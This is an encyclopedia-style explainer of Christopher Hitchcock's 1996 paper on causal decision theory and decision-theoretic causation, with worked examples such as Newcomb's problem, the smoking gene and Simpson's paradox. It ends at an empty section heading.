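# Hitchcock's "Causal Decision Theory and Decision-Theoretic Causation" (1996)

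## The question the paper asks and the two theories it compares

*Causal Decision Theory and Decision-theoretic Causation* (1996) is a paper by the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock about how the theory of causation and the theory of rational choice fit together. It appeared in the journal *Noûs*, volume 30, number 4, pages 508 to 526. Hitchcock returned to the subject in *What is the 'Cause' in Causal Decision Theory?* (2013) and *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2016), both of which are in Caltech Library's publication list.

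Some philosophers explain causation in terms of probability, and others explain rational choice in terms of probability. Both face the problem that two things can be correlated although neither causes the other, and both solve it in the same way. They choose a *partition*, a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true, and look at the probabilities within each possibility, or *cell*. With the right partition, the misleading correlation disappears. Hitchcock takes this similarity as a sign that the two theories are systematically connected, and asks which of them explains the other.

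The familiar answer puts causation first. On this view, the theory of decision has its structure because it is meant to tell us about the expected effects of our actions. Hitchcock sees this view reflected in the name "causal decision theory". It seems sensible, but if the theory of decision took its mathematical form from the theory of causation, we still need to explain where the theory of causation got that form. Hitchcock therefore explores the opposite order, which he calls *decision-theoretic causation*, where a theory of decision comes first and explains why a probabilistic theory of causation has the form it has.

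"First" here means *conceptually prior*. Concept A is prior to concept B if we can explain A without B but can't explain B without A. For example, marriage and death are prior to widowhood, because we can explain both without mentioning widows but need both to explain what a widow is. So Hitchcock's question isn't about which theory philosophers invented earlier, or whether causes existed before there were agents to think about them.

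This account of the paper's argument relies on its published introduction and later authors' reports. In a footnote to *A Deliberative Account of Causation* (2016), Fernandes reports that Hitchcock appeals to the "perspectival character of deliberation" to defend a probabilistic account of causation. Roughly, a choice looks different to the person making it than to an onlooker, and this difference affects which probabilities to use.

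Price and Liu have since posed a bolder version of the question. Suppose A causes B, and it is rational for someone who wants B to do A. They ask whether the causal fact makes the choice rational, which they call the objectivist view, or whether the rationality of the choice constitutes the causal fact, which they call the subjectivist view. Causal decision theorists usually seem to presuppose objectivism, but Price and Liu think that nobody has to. Their question goes further than Hitchcock's introduction, which concerns the mathematical structure of a theory of causation. Someone could accept that decision explains why our theory of causation has the structure it does, and still think that causal facts don't depend on what anyone has reason to do.

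Hitchcock had touched on the link three years before. In *A Generalized Probabilistic Theory of Causal Relevance* (1993), he imagined a doctor choosing a dose for a patient. The chance of recovery is 0.2 on a placebo, 0.4 on a moderate dose and 0.9 on a strong dose, which also has toxic side effects. Hitchcock argued that, apart from information about side effects and cost, the doctor needs to know only the chance of recovery at each dose. She doesn't need to decide whether a moderate dose causes recovery in some absolute sense or only in comparison with a placebo. He speculated that we are interested in these probabilities, rather than others we could compute, because we need them to make decisions. He conceded that the connection needed more work, which the 1996 paper seems to attempt.

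### Causes that raise probabilities

David Hume defined a cause as an object of a kind that is always followed by objects of another kind. Smoking causes lung cancer but does not fit this definition, because many smokers never develop the disease. On a *probabilistic theory of causation*, a cause only has to raise the probability of its effect when we hold the right background factors fixed.

Hitchcock's own survey of these theories, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997), which he revised in 2018, begins with a version that leaves the background factors out. Write $P(E \mid C)$ for the probability of $E$ given $C$, which is the probability that both occur divided by the probability that $C$ occurs. Then $C$ causes $E$ just in case

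$$P(E \mid C) > P(E \mid \text{not-}C).$$

This formula is too simple. For example, when the air pressure drops, the mercury in a barometer falls, and a storm often follows soon afterwards. A storm is therefore much more likely given that the mercury has fallen than given that it has not, so the formula wrongly implies that the falling mercury causes the storm.

Invented numbers can illustrate the failure. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 days have low pressure, and that storms follow on 80% of those days and 5% of the others. The mercury falls on 90% of the low-pressure days and 5% of the others, and at a given pressure the barometer's errors are unrelated to whether a storm follows. The mercury then falls on 220 days, and about 66% of those days bring a storm, against about 7% of the days when it stays up. But among the low-pressure days, the chance of a storm is 80% whether or not the mercury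 falls, and among the others it is 5% either way.

Philosophers call the overall correlation *spurious*: neither thing causes the other, and here they share a cause. The pressure *screens off* the barometer from the storm, meaning that the correlation vanishes once we hold the pressure fixed. In symbols, $C$ screens off $A$ from $E$ when

$$P(E \mid A \text{ and } C) = P(E \mid C).$$

The term "screening off" comes from Hans Reichenbach, whose posthumous book *The Direction of Time* (1956) contains the first fully developed probabilistic theory of causation. Reichenbach noticed that an intermediate link in a causal chain screens off correlations, just as a common cause does. If smoking causes cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs, then among people with the same amount of tar, smoking makes no further difference to the chance of cancer, even though it is still a cause. So we can't dismiss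 a correlation as non-causal just because some factor screens it off. Reichenbach required that a cause precede its effect and raise its probability, and that no factor earlier than the cause, or simultaneous with it, screen off one from the other. Patrick Suppes independently reached an equivalent definition in 1970. Later theorists replaced the screening-off requirement with a partition of background contexts.

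A second defect of defining causation as probability-raising alone is that probability-raising is symmetric. If smoking raises the probability of cancer, it follows mathematically that cancer raises the probability that the patient smoked. Causation usually runs in only one direction, so the definition needs something else to determine that direction. Reichenbach's definition uses time, and another proposal, the agency theory of causation, uses the standpoint of someone choosing what to do.

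Theories of this kind were among the leading accounts of causation in the second half of the twentieth century. In the 2018 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Hitchcock writes that causal modelling, in which researchers draw causal relations as arrows in a graph, has largely replaced them.

### Choices and expected utility

Decision theorists score each available act by its *expected utility*. They list the states the world might be in, assign a number (a utility) to the outcome of the act in each state, and take the average, weighting each number by the probability of the state:

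$$EU(A) = \sum_i P(S_i \text{ if } A)\, U(A \text{ and } S_i).$$

The probabilities used to weight the outcomes have to depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass the exam, and also if he is going to fail, so he shouldn't study. He overlooks the fact that studying makes passing more likely.

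One way to make the probabilities of the states depend on the act is to use the conditional probability $P(S_i \mid A)$. The resulting rule, *evidential decision theory*, weighs outcomes by their probability conditional on the act. It gives the student the right advice. But a conditional probability measures how strongly one thing indicates another, and one thing can indicate another without influencing it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, although the first toss does not affect the second. *Causal decision theory* weighs outcomes by what the act would bring about, whatever else the act may be evidence for.

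The standard case in which the two rules recommend different choices is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted you would take only that box, and has left the box empty if it predicted you would take both. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time whichever you choose, and utility is measured in dollars. On the evidential rule, taking one box is worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $101,000, so you should take one. On the causal rule, you should take both, because your choice can't change whether the million is in the box. If $p$ is your probability that it is there, taking one box is worth $p$ times a million,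 and taking both is worth $1,000 more.

Philosophers still disagree about who is right. Those who take one box point out that people like them end up richer, and causal decision theorists answer that the set-up rewards irrationality. Philosophers also disagree about whether the theory should be called "causal". Brian Hedden argued in 2023, following points that Hitchcock had made in 2013, that under the theory we should pick the act that would have the best outcome if we performed it, which is not quite the same as picking the act with the best effects. Hedden would rather call it counterfactual decision theory. J. Dimitri Gallow replied in 2024 that the theory doesn't need a new name. This dispute matters for the familiar answer to Hitchcock's question, which relies on the idea that the whole point of the theory is to track effects.

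### The same obstacle

Newcomb's problem is outlandish, but less outlandish problems share its structure. Armendt, in *Rational Decision Theory* (1983), lists it with the prisoner's dilemma and "Fisher's smoking gene problem" as well-known counterexamples to the rule of maximizing conditional expected utility. The smoking gene problem is the most useful of these for Hitchcock's comparison because it raises difficulties for both theories.

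Suppose smoking were harmless, but a certain gene both disposed people to smoke and, by a separate route, gave them cancer. Smokers would still get cancer more often than non-smokers, because more of them would carry the gene. Anyone who thinks that causes are simply whatever raises the probability of their effects would have to conclude, wrongly, that smoking causes cancer.

Suppose someone who knows all this, and who would enjoy a cigarette, is deciding whether to smoke. Smoking would be a sign that she has the gene, so if cancer is bad enough, by the evidential rule she should abstain. But she already either has the gene or lacks it, so by abstaining she would give up the pleasure without protecting herself from anything. A spurious correlation can therefore mislead someone making a choice, just as it misled the theorist of causation.

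Like Hitchcock, Ismael and Price see the parallel, and in *Two Bits of Noûs From 1979* they find it in Nancy Cartwright's work on causal laws. Cartwright's example is a letter from the insurer TIAA, whose policyholders live longer on average than other people with life insurance. Buying a policy is still a poor strategy for living longer. Cartwright concluded that we need causal laws to tell effective strategies from ineffective ones. Ismael and Price compare this with the popular argument that we need a causal decision theory because evidential decision theory gives bad advice where correlations are spurious.

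Ellery Eells used screening off to resist that argument in the early 1980s. He held that the evidential rule, properly applied, already gives the causal answers. Suppose that the gene works by producing a craving, and that the smoker can feel whether she has the craving before she decides. Smoking then gives her no further evidence about the gene, so the evidential rule permits smoking. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after the inner "tickle" that screens off the gene from the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal decision theory collects the replies. David Lewis and John Pollock objected that some agents don't know their own beliefs and desires, or don't act on them, and that a theory of rational choice should cover these people too. Paul Horwich added that an agent might know what she wants but not how her wants lead to her choice, so the choice could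 still be informative.

The outcome matters to anyone who wants to treat decision as conceptually prior to causation, because a rule of choice that mentions causes can hardly have that priority. They need a rule that recommends the same choices as causal decision theory without using any causal notion. Eells's defence would be one way to get such a rule if it worked for every agent, but the objections give good reason to doubt that it does.

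In an earlier version of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Probabilistic Causation*, Hitchcock notes that some versions of causal decision theory closely resemble the repaired theory of causation, which holds background factors fixed. But two theories could share every formula and still interpret probability differently. Most defenders of probabilistic causation take their probabilities to be objective features of the world, such as frequencies, while decision theorists commonly work with an agent's degrees of belief. Brian Skyrms is an exception. In *Causal Necessity* (1980), he read the probabilities in the theory of causation as the degrees of belief of a certain kind of rational agent, and gave a version of causal decision theory with almost the same structure.

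## How a partition removes misleading correlations in both theories

### Holding the other causes fixed

In the barometer example, a common cause made two things look connected when neither affected the other. Background correlations can also hide a real cause. Cartwright (1979), in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, imagined that smoking causes heart disease, that exercise prevents it even more effectively, and that smokers tend to exercise. Smokers could then have less heart disease than non-smokers. Here are some invented rates of heart disease:

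| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| People who exercise | 10% | 5% |
| People who don't | 40% | 30% |

Smoking raises the risk of heart disease both for people who exercise and for people who don't. But if 90% of smokers exercise and only 10% of non-smokers do, then overall 13% of smokers get heart disease, compared with 27.5% of non-smokers. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

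Cartwright's solution is to compare people only with others who are alike in every other factor that causes or prevents the effect. List those factors, and suppose each is either present or absent. Each full combination is one cell of the partition, or one background context, so $n$ factors give $2^n$ cells. On Cartwright's condition, $C$ causes $E$ just in case, in every cell $K$,

$$P(E \mid C \text{ and } K) > P(E \mid K).$$

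Ellery Eells developed a theory loosely based on Cartwright's in *Probabilistic Causality* (1991). He compared the cases with $C$ to the cases without it:

$$P(E \mid C \text{ and } K) > P(E \mid \text{not-}C \text{ and } K).$$

The two inequalities are equivalent as long as $C$ is sometimes present and sometimes absent within the cell, because $P(E \mid K)$ is then an average of the two probabilities that Eells compares.

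The list must omit anything that $C$ itself brings about, such as the tar that smoking leaves in the lungs. Cartwright therefore excluded every factor that $C$ causes, but admitted that this excludes too much. Some people might have tar in their lungs from polluted air, for instance, and we would want to hold that tar fixed. She kept the rule because she could find no better one that avoided referring to what caused what on particular occasions.

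### Averaging over what the agent can't change

Brian Skyrms's version of causal decision theory also begins by dividing up the possibilities. He separated the factors that the agent can't influence from those she may influence, and scored an act $A$ by what he called its *K-expectation*:

$$U(A) = \sum_i P(K_i) \sum_j P(O_j \mid K_i \text{ and } A)\, u(O_j \text{ and } K_i \text{ and } A).$$

Each $K_i$ is a full specification of the factors outside her influence, and exactly one of them is true. Each $O_j$ is a way the factors she may influence could turn out. $P$ is her degree of belief, and $u$ measures how much she values a combination of act, background and result. She first supposes that one $K_i$ is true and averages the values of the possible results, weighting each by how likely it is if she does $A$. She does this for every $K_i$, then averages these averages, weighting each by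 how likely she thinks that $K_i$ is.

David Lewis gave a shorter formula in 1981:

$$U(A) = \sum_K P(K)\, u(K \text{ and } A).$$

Each $K$ is a *dependency hypothesis*, a complete account of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on her present act. $P(K)$ is her degree of belief in $K$, and $u(K \text{ and } A)$ is the value of doing $A$ if $K$ is true. Expanding $u(K \text{ and } A)$ into an average over the possible results gives Skyrms's formula (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "Causal Decision Theory").

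Skyrms's and Lewis's cells can look different. For the smoker worried about her genes, one of Skyrms's cells might be "I have the gene", while the matching cell for Lewis would be "my chance of cancer would be 50% if I smoked and 50% if I didn't". Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, proved that this difference doesn't affect the score if each cell, together with the act, settles the chances of the results, one partition is a finer version of the other, and the agent has no inside information about how chancy events will turn out.

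Both formulas weight a cell by $P(K)$, its probability before we take the act into account. Armendt (1986), in *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory*, showed that if we use $P(K \mid A)$ instead, the sum always equals the value that evidential decision theory gives the act, however we divide up the possibilities. With $P(K)$ as the weight, the answer can depend on which partition we choose.

If we put every possibility into a single cell, the partition no longer removes misleading correlations in either theory. Lewis's formula becomes the evidential rule, and Cartwright's condition becomes the simple idea that causes raise the probability of their effects.

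### The smoking gene in numbers

Suppose that half of all people have the gene, and that 80% of those with the gene smoke, compared with 20% of those without it. The chance of cancer is 0.5 with the gene and 0.1 without it, whether or not someone smokes. It follows that 80% of smokers have the gene, but only 20% of non-smokers do. The overall chance of cancer is therefore

$$0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.42$$

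for smokers, and

$$0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.18$$

for non-smokers. Smoking seems to more than double the risk. But among people with the gene, the risk is 0.5 either way, and among people without it, the risk is 0.1 either way. Smoking doesn't raise the probability of cancer in either cell, so on Cartwright's and Eells's conditions it doesn't cause cancer.

Now suppose the smoker values the pleasure of smoking at +10 and cancer at −100. On the evidential rule, smoking is worth $10 - 0.42 \times 100 = -32$, and abstaining is worth $-0.18 \times 100 = -18$, so she should abstain.

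On the causal rule, she works out the value of each act in each cell:

| | With the gene | Without the gene | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −40 | 0 | −20 |
| Abstain | −50 | −10 | −30 |

The average gives each cell a weight of 0.5, because smoking can't change whether she has the gene. Smoking comes out ahead by 10, the value of the pleasure, and would do so however bad cancer was. The evidential rule would permit smoking only if the pleasure were worth at least 24. Armendt applied the evidential rule to a more extreme case, with the pleasure worth 2 and cancer −1,000. Smoking then scores about −738 and abstaining about −260.

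A real smoker might not know whether the gene or smoking causes cancer. Stalnaker's *Letter to David Lewis* (1980, written in 1972) describes a man who thinks both explanations are equally likely. Stalnaker proposed that the man should ask how probable it is that he would get cancer if he were to smoke, which can differ from the conditional probability of cancer given that he smokes. Stalnaker wrote that when an act is evidence for something good but does nothing to bring it about, "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" for doing it.

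Lewis's formula can handle the same uncertainty. Suppose the second explanation is that smoking itself raises the chance of cancer from 0.18 to 0.42, so both explanations fit the same statistics. If the smoker were sure of this explanation, smoking would be worth −32 and abstaining −18 on the causal rule too. If she thinks the two explanations are equally likely, smoking is worth −26, halfway between −20 and −32, and abstaining is worth −24, halfway between −30 and −18, so she should now abstain. The evidential values stay at −32 and −18, because the statistics are the same whichever explanation is true.

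### Comparing the two partitions

The two theories divide up the possibilities in similar ways, but they don't do the same thing with the results:

| | Eells's theory of causation | Causal decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| What a cell holds fixed | The other factors that matter to the effect | The relevant factors outside the agent's influence (Skyrms), or how results depend on the act (Lewis) |
| What a cell leaves open | Whatever the cause brings about | Whatever the act may influence |
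| Whose probabilities | Objective probabilities in a population | The agent's degrees of belief |
| How to reach a verdict | Require the same verdict in every cell | Average over the cells |

Eells's cells describe the different circumstances that can arise in one kind of population, so only Lewis's cells can also differ in which causal laws are true, as in the example of the uncertain smoker.

For Eells, a probability is roughly the frequency we would approach if the same kind of set-up kept producing populations. A degree of belief needn't match any such frequency. In Armendt's example, we know that a coin is biased 2:1, but not whether it favours heads or tails. If we think the two biases are equally likely, our degree of belief in heads is 1/2, even though the coin's chance of landing heads is either 2/3 or 1/3. In causal decision theory, the agent has to weight the cells by her degree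 of belief in each, because she doesn't know which cell she is in.

Cartwright's own rule for strategies is halfway between the two theories. She said that a strategy works if it raises the probability of the goal on average over the cells, and called her formula "structurally identical" to one of Skyrms's. But she used the probabilities of the actual world instead of an agent's beliefs, because she thought that whether a strategy works is an objective fact. In her example, spraying oil on swamps helped canal builders to stop malaria and burying contaminated blankets did not, and this would have been so whatever the builders believed.

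Averaging can give a different result from Eells's test. A drug might raise the chance of recovery from 0.5 to 0.9 in one type of patient and lower it from 0.5 to 0.3 in another, equally common type. A doctor who can't tell the two types apart should expect a recovery rate of 0.6 with the drug and 0.5 without it, so she should prescribe it if recovery is all that matters. But the drug doesn't raise the chance of recovery in every cell, so Eells would call it a *mixed* cause of recovery, not a positive one.

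The doctor's answer also depends on how common each type is. If fewer than a third of patients were of the type that benefits, she should withhold the drug. Eells's verdict would be the same whatever the mix of the two types.

If a cause raises the probability of its effect in every cell, it also does so on average, whatever weights we give the cells. This is why Cartwright could say that introducing a cause of a goal is always an effective way of pursuing it, leaving aside any drawbacks. But the drug example shows that a strategy can be effective without raising the probability of the goal in every cell.

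Cartwright defended the requirement that a cause raise the probability of its effect in every cell. She argued that when a cause fails to do so, there must be a reason, such as an interaction with another factor. Swallowing acid can kill you, and so can swallowing alkali, but swallowing both might do no harm. She would therefore say that acid without alkali causes death. Similarly, we could say that the drug causes recovery in one type of patient and prevents it in the other.

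Skyrms proposed a weaker requirement, under which a cause must raise the probability of its effect in at least one cell and lower it in none. The drug fails this test too. Eells preferred his own requirement because it lets us describe the probabilities more precisely, but he conceded that Skyrms's was coherent.

In his 1993 paper, Hitchcock took this concession as a sign that we make causal claims to convey information about probabilities. On his view, the full causal story includes the chance of the effect at each level of the cause, in every cell. "Positive cause" and "mixed cause" are rough summaries of this information. So is an average, but it is useful to someone who must act without knowing which cell she is in. If the doctor had a test for the two types of patient, she could give the drug only to those it helps, and the overall recovery rate would rise to 0.7.

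This difference creates a difficulty for decision-theoretic causation. The needs of a decision-maker could explain why we look at probabilities within cells, but they don't obviously explain why a cause must pass the test in all of them. One possible answer is that people have different beliefs about which cell they are in. Someone who wants an effect can use a cause that works in every cell, whatever her beliefs, but the drug is useful only to people with the right beliefs.

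### Why the cells are normally described in causal terms

So far, every description of the cells has used a causal notion. Cartwright defines them by other causes, Skyrms by factors outside the agent's influence, and Lewis by what depends causally on what. It would be simpler if we could specify a partition without mentioning causation.

Holding as much as possible fixed keeps us from missing an important factor like the gene, but it can also hold fixed something that the act or cause affects. The student who decided not to study made this mistake when he partitioned by passing and failing, since studying could change whether he passed. We would make the same mistake if we held tar fixed when asking whether smoking causes cancer.

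We can also go wrong by holding irrelevant factors fixed. Cartwright's example is the graduate school at Berkeley, which was accused of discriminating against women because it rejected a larger share of them than of men. When Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell looked at the 85 departments separately, they found that most admitted women at about the same rate as men or a higher one. Women had tended to apply to departments that rejected most of their applicants. Cartwright thought this a good defence against the charge. But suppose the difference had disappeared only when someone divided the applicants by roller-skating ability. Nobody would accept that as a defence, because we don't believe that roller-skating affects admission.

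Cartwright rejected the objection that irrelevant factors make no difference to the true probabilities and that any apparent difference is an accident of limited data. She replied that some of these correlations pass every reasonable statistical test and persist over time and across random samples. Anyone who dismisses them as false needs an account of what makes a probability true, and this account would have to rule out the same correlations that holding only causal factors fixed rules out.

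Cartwright thought that we need causal laws to tell good strategies from bad ones because we can't choose the right partition without them. She also thought that two worlds could have the same probabilities but different causal laws. This is a strong case for putting causation before decision. However, her condition for causation also uses a list of causes, and she said that it was not an analysis of causation. The case therefore leaves open Hitchcock's question of where the theory of causation got its form.

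Critics objected that Skyrms's theory needs causal judgements, which makes the theory of rational choice depend on a theory of causation. In *Rational Decision Theory*, Armendt replied that we can identify suitable cells by looking at how their descriptions figure in an agent's preferences. If he is right, someone who treats decision as more basic than causation could choose the partition without already having a theory of causation.

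### How causal is causal decision theory?

The dispute over the name "causal decision theory" depends on which causal notion the theory uses. Hitchcock argued in 2013 that this notion isn't the relation philosophers usually mean when they ask whether one event caused another.

A case from Brian Hedden's *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2023) shows the difference. You want a window broken, and someone has already thrown a rock that will break it. If you throw your own rock, it will knock the other one aside and break the window instead. Your throw would cause the window to break, but the window would have broken anyway, so throwing is a waste of effort. This case is a problem for the view that we should choose acts according to how likely they are to cause good results, and it is the first of Hedden's three objections to causal decision theory.

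Gallow agrees that you shouldn't throw, but thinks this is what causal decision theorists have said all along. Like Hitchcock, he distinguishes causing an event from influencing whether it happens. Your throw would cause the window to break, and you would be responsible for the damage, but you have no influence over whether the window breaks. Gallow argues that Lewis and Skyrms built their theories on influence, even if they sometimes wrote loosely about causing good results.

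Hedden's second objection is about acts that are valuable in themselves. Suppose you can go for a walk or sit at home before dinner, and you like walking. You also hope for cake instead of jello, but someone has already made the dessert. Hedden argues that causal decision theory would ignore the walk's value because the walk doesn't cause itself. Gallow points out that Lewis's formula scores the act and the cell together. If a walk and cake are each worth 2, and cake and jello are equally likely, walking scores 3 and sitting at home scores 1.

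The third objection concerns which propositions can serve as cells. Let $Q$ be the claim that the initial state of the universe and the laws of nature together guarantee that you take bet A. Bet A wins you $1 if $Q$ is true and loses you $10 if it is false. Bet B wins $10 if $Q$ is true and loses $1 if it is false. You are almost certain that the laws are deterministic. If we use $Q$ and not-$Q$ as the cells, bet B looks better in both. But you can't win bet B, because $Q$ is false if you take it. Hedden thinks Lewis would have to accept these cells, since you can't control the initial state of the universe or its laws. Gallow replies that a dependency hypothesis can't depend on what you choose, and $Q$ may. If you take bet A and $Q$ is true, $Q$ would have been false had you taken bet B.

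Anyone who wants to explain causation in terms of decision has to say what stays fixed when we imagine choosing differently, without relying on the notion of causal influence. If Hedden is right, this approach might seem easier, because we could replace talk of causes with talk of what would happen if we acted differently, but such statements have more than one reading. If you took both boxes in Newcomb's problem, it can sound true that you would have got the million if you had taken one, because the predictor would have foreseen it. Gallow explains that causal decision theorists need a different reading, which holds fixed everything except your choice and whatever it causally influences.

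## Deriving causal claims from a deliberating agent's probabilities

The nearest worked-out version of the decision-theoretic causation that Hitchcock explores comes from Huw Price, in *Agency and Probabilistic Causality* (1991), and from Price and Peter Menzies, in *Causation as a Secondary Quality* (1993). On their view, A causes B just in case bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. We can set out the approach in steps:

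1. Start with the evidential rule, which doesn't mention causes.
2. Work out which conditional probabilities someone should use while she is deciding. These are her *agent probabilities*: the probability of each outcome given each act, judged from the standpoint of someone who treats the act as a free choice.
3. Say that A causes B if A raises the probability of B by this measure:

$$P_{\text{agent}}(B \mid A) > P_{\text{agent}}(B \mid \text{not-}A).$$

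This is the formula that failed for the barometer, but with different probabilities. If you decide to push the mercury down yourself, a storm is no more likely than before, so the falling mercury no longer counts as a cause of the storm. The new probabilities also give causation a direction, because if you could give yourself cancer at will, doing so would be no sign that you had smoked.

In *The Direction of Causation* (1992), Price argues that we treat our acts as statistically independent of everything except "what we come to call" their effects. In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (2011), Price recommends reading this claim "in reverse". On this reading, an act's effects are whatever still depends on it, in probability, when we are deciding whether to do it. We don't identify the effects first and then let their probabilities depend on the act.

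### Where the partition comes from

Hitchcock's published introduction doesn't give the following derivation, but it is one way to explain why a theory of causation should use a partition. For any partition into cells $K$, the probability of $B$ given $A$ is

$$P(B \mid A) = \sum_K P(K \mid A)\, P(B \mid A \text{ and } K).$$

Misleading correlations get in through $P(K \mid A)$, because an act can be evidence about which cell we are in. Someone who treats her act as independent of the cells can replace $P(K \mid A)$ with $P(K)$:

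$$P_{\text{agent}}(B \mid A) = \sum_K P(K)\, P(B \mid A \text{ and } K).$$

Skyrms and Lewis weight their cells the same way. So an agent can start with the evidential rule, treat her act as free, and arrive at the formula of causal decision theory. She still has to know which things to treat as independent of her act.

The derived condition averages over the cells, so it is weaker than Eells's test. A drug that helps one type of patient and harms another would count as a cause of recovery whenever it helps on average.

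In the smoking gene case, half of all people have the gene. If choosing to smoke gives the agent no evidence about whether she has the gene, her probability of cancer is $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.3$ whichever act she chooses. Smoking therefore isn't a cause of cancer. With these probabilities, the evidential rule gives −20 for smoking and −30 for abstaining, the same values as the causal rule.

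Now suppose that smoking does some harm of its own, adding 0.2 to the risk of cancer with or without the gene:

| | Risk with the gene | Risk without the gene | Agent probability | Rate in the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Abstain | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.18 |

Smoking now counts as a cause, and the evidential rule gives −40 for smoking and −30 for abstaining, so she should abstain. The agent probabilities differ by 0.2, the amount smoking adds, while the population rates differ by a larger 0.44 because smokers are also more likely to have the gene.

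### Eells's defence of the evidential rule

These results depend on the agent's choice being no evidence about the gene. Eells meant his tickle defence to show that this is always so for a rational agent. In *Rational Decision and Causality*, he agreed that we should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he didn't think this was a reason to give up the evidential rule.

Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, sets out the assumptions behind this defence. A rational agent knows that her choices depend only on her beliefs, her desires and her deliberation, and she is sufficiently aware of what these are. The gene can then affect her choice only through things she already knows about. If $R$ describes her beliefs and desires, it follows that

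$$P(\text{gene} \mid \text{she chooses to smoke, and } R) = P(\text{gene} \mid \text{she chooses to abstain, and } R).$$

Her motives may still be evidence about whether she has the gene. In the original case, where smoking is harmless, a craving that makes her 80% sure she has it would raise her probability of cancer to 0.42 whether she smokes or abstains.

Eells's original argument assumed that a common cause screens off its joint effects from each other, which would be an awkward starting point for explaining causation in terms of decision. In *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, Eells and Sober defended the evidential rule without this assumption. They concluded that the rule presupposes something about the nature of rational deliberation, not causality, as such an explanation requires.

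The defence also needs an assumption about slips, because people don't always do what they choose. Armendt discusses an example from Bas van Fraassen in which two prisoners each decide whether to rat on the other. Each believes that the other's choice will probably match his own, although neither influences the other. A prisoner who knows his own motives can screen off this correlation. But suppose each also thinks that he might slip and do the opposite of what he chose, and that the other tends to slip when he does. Slips don't come from beliefs and desires, so self-knowledge won't remove this second correlation.

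Eells and Sober replied that the less an agent's decision controls what he does, the less appropriate it is to apply a theory of rational choice. Armendt accepts this for someone who would do the same thing whatever he decided. But even when an agent's decision makes a difference to what he does, his failures to carry it out can be correlated with the outcome, and in such cases following the evidential rule can lead to a bad choice.

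Slips can cause more trouble for a theory of causation than for a theory of choice. In the earlier case where smoking is harmless, suppose the agent is equally likely to choose to smoke or to abstain. If she has the gene and chooses to abstain, there is a 20% chance that she will smoke anyway, and she never slips otherwise. The probability of cancer is then about 0.32 if she smokes and 0.28 if she doesn't. The evidential rule still favours smoking, with an expected utility of about −22 against −28 for abstaining. But because cancer is slightly more probable if she smokes, smoking wrongly counts as a cause of cancer.

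We can avoid this by asking what her *choice* is evidence for, since her probability of cancer is 0.3 whichever she chooses. Fernandes's account has this form. Roughly, one type of event causes another if deciding on the first for the sake of the second would be good evidence that the second will happen.

Price wants a guarantee that doesn't depend on finding a revealing motive in each case. He asks us to imagine that a random device assigns people to smoke or abstain. Those assigned to smoke would be no more likely to have the gene than those assigned to abstain, and Price holds that a deliberating agent's probabilities should be the same as in this random version. This leaves open what entitles her to treat an ordinary choice like a random one; Price reports Hitchcock's suggestion that free action might be a kind of "fiction".

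### When the best act is to do nothing

Sometimes the best act is one that doesn't influence the outcome we want. Suppose a seedling has a 0.9 chance of surviving if a gardener leaves it alone and a 0.5 chance if she moves it. She should leave it alone, and it seems natural to say that doing so has no influence on whether it survives.

The evidential rule makes it hard to describe the gardener's choice this way. If she thinks she is equally likely to interfere or to leave the seedling alone, her overall probability that it will survive is 0.7, and leaving it alone raises this to 0.9. The overall probability is always an average over the available acts, so any act that beats the average raises the probability. Holding hidden common causes fixed doesn't solve the problem, because the same is true within every cell. Causal decision theorists can simply say that she shouldn't interfere.

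The reversed account implies that leaving the seedling alone causes it to survive. Perhaps we can accept this, since we sometimes say that a plant lived because nobody disturbed it. Another option is to follow Hitchcock's 1993 paper and only compare one act with another. The gardener then needs to know only that the seedling is more likely to survive if she leaves it alone than if she moves it.

### The placebo case

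A free act can also affect an outcome by an unexpected route. James Woodward, who explains causation in terms of manipulation but doesn't define it through human agency, raised this objection against Menzies and Price. Suppose 40% of patients recover without treatment and 60% recover when a doctor gives them a drug, and the increase occurs only because being given a drug makes patients feel better. The doctor's free choice to give the drug raises the probability of recovery, and patients take the drug whenever she makes that choice. Taking the drug therefore seems to count as a cause of recovery, although the drug itself does nothing.

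Giving patients the drug does help them, so the doctor hasn't made a bad decision. The mistake is to attribute the effect of her giving the drug to the drug itself. Woodward's solution is to consider only *interventions*, changes to one thing that can affect a second thing only through the first. The doctor's act isn't an intervention on whether patients take the drug, because it also affects their recovery by raising their expectations.

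Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, concedes that Woodward is "entirely right" about this, but thinks an agency theory can allow for it. He compares the case to the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars's story of John, who works in a tie shop and learns to correct his colour judgements for unusual lighting. We can similarly treat what we learn from our free acts as a first judgement that may need correcting.

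One way for the doctor to correct hers would be to consider more acts. She could hide the drug in a patient's food, or openly hand out a sugar pill:

| | Patient thinks it is medicine | Patient doesn't know about it |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 60% recover | 40% recover |
| Sugar pill | 60% recover | 40% recover |

Whatever the patient believes, choosing the drug over the sugar pill now makes no difference. The doctor can describe these acts without mentioning causes, but she needs a reason to think they are the right acts to compare. Woodward can say she is looking for an intervention. Someone who wants to explain causation in terms of decision can't simply use that answer, because the definition of an intervention already mentions causal routes.

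### Single events and causes out of reach

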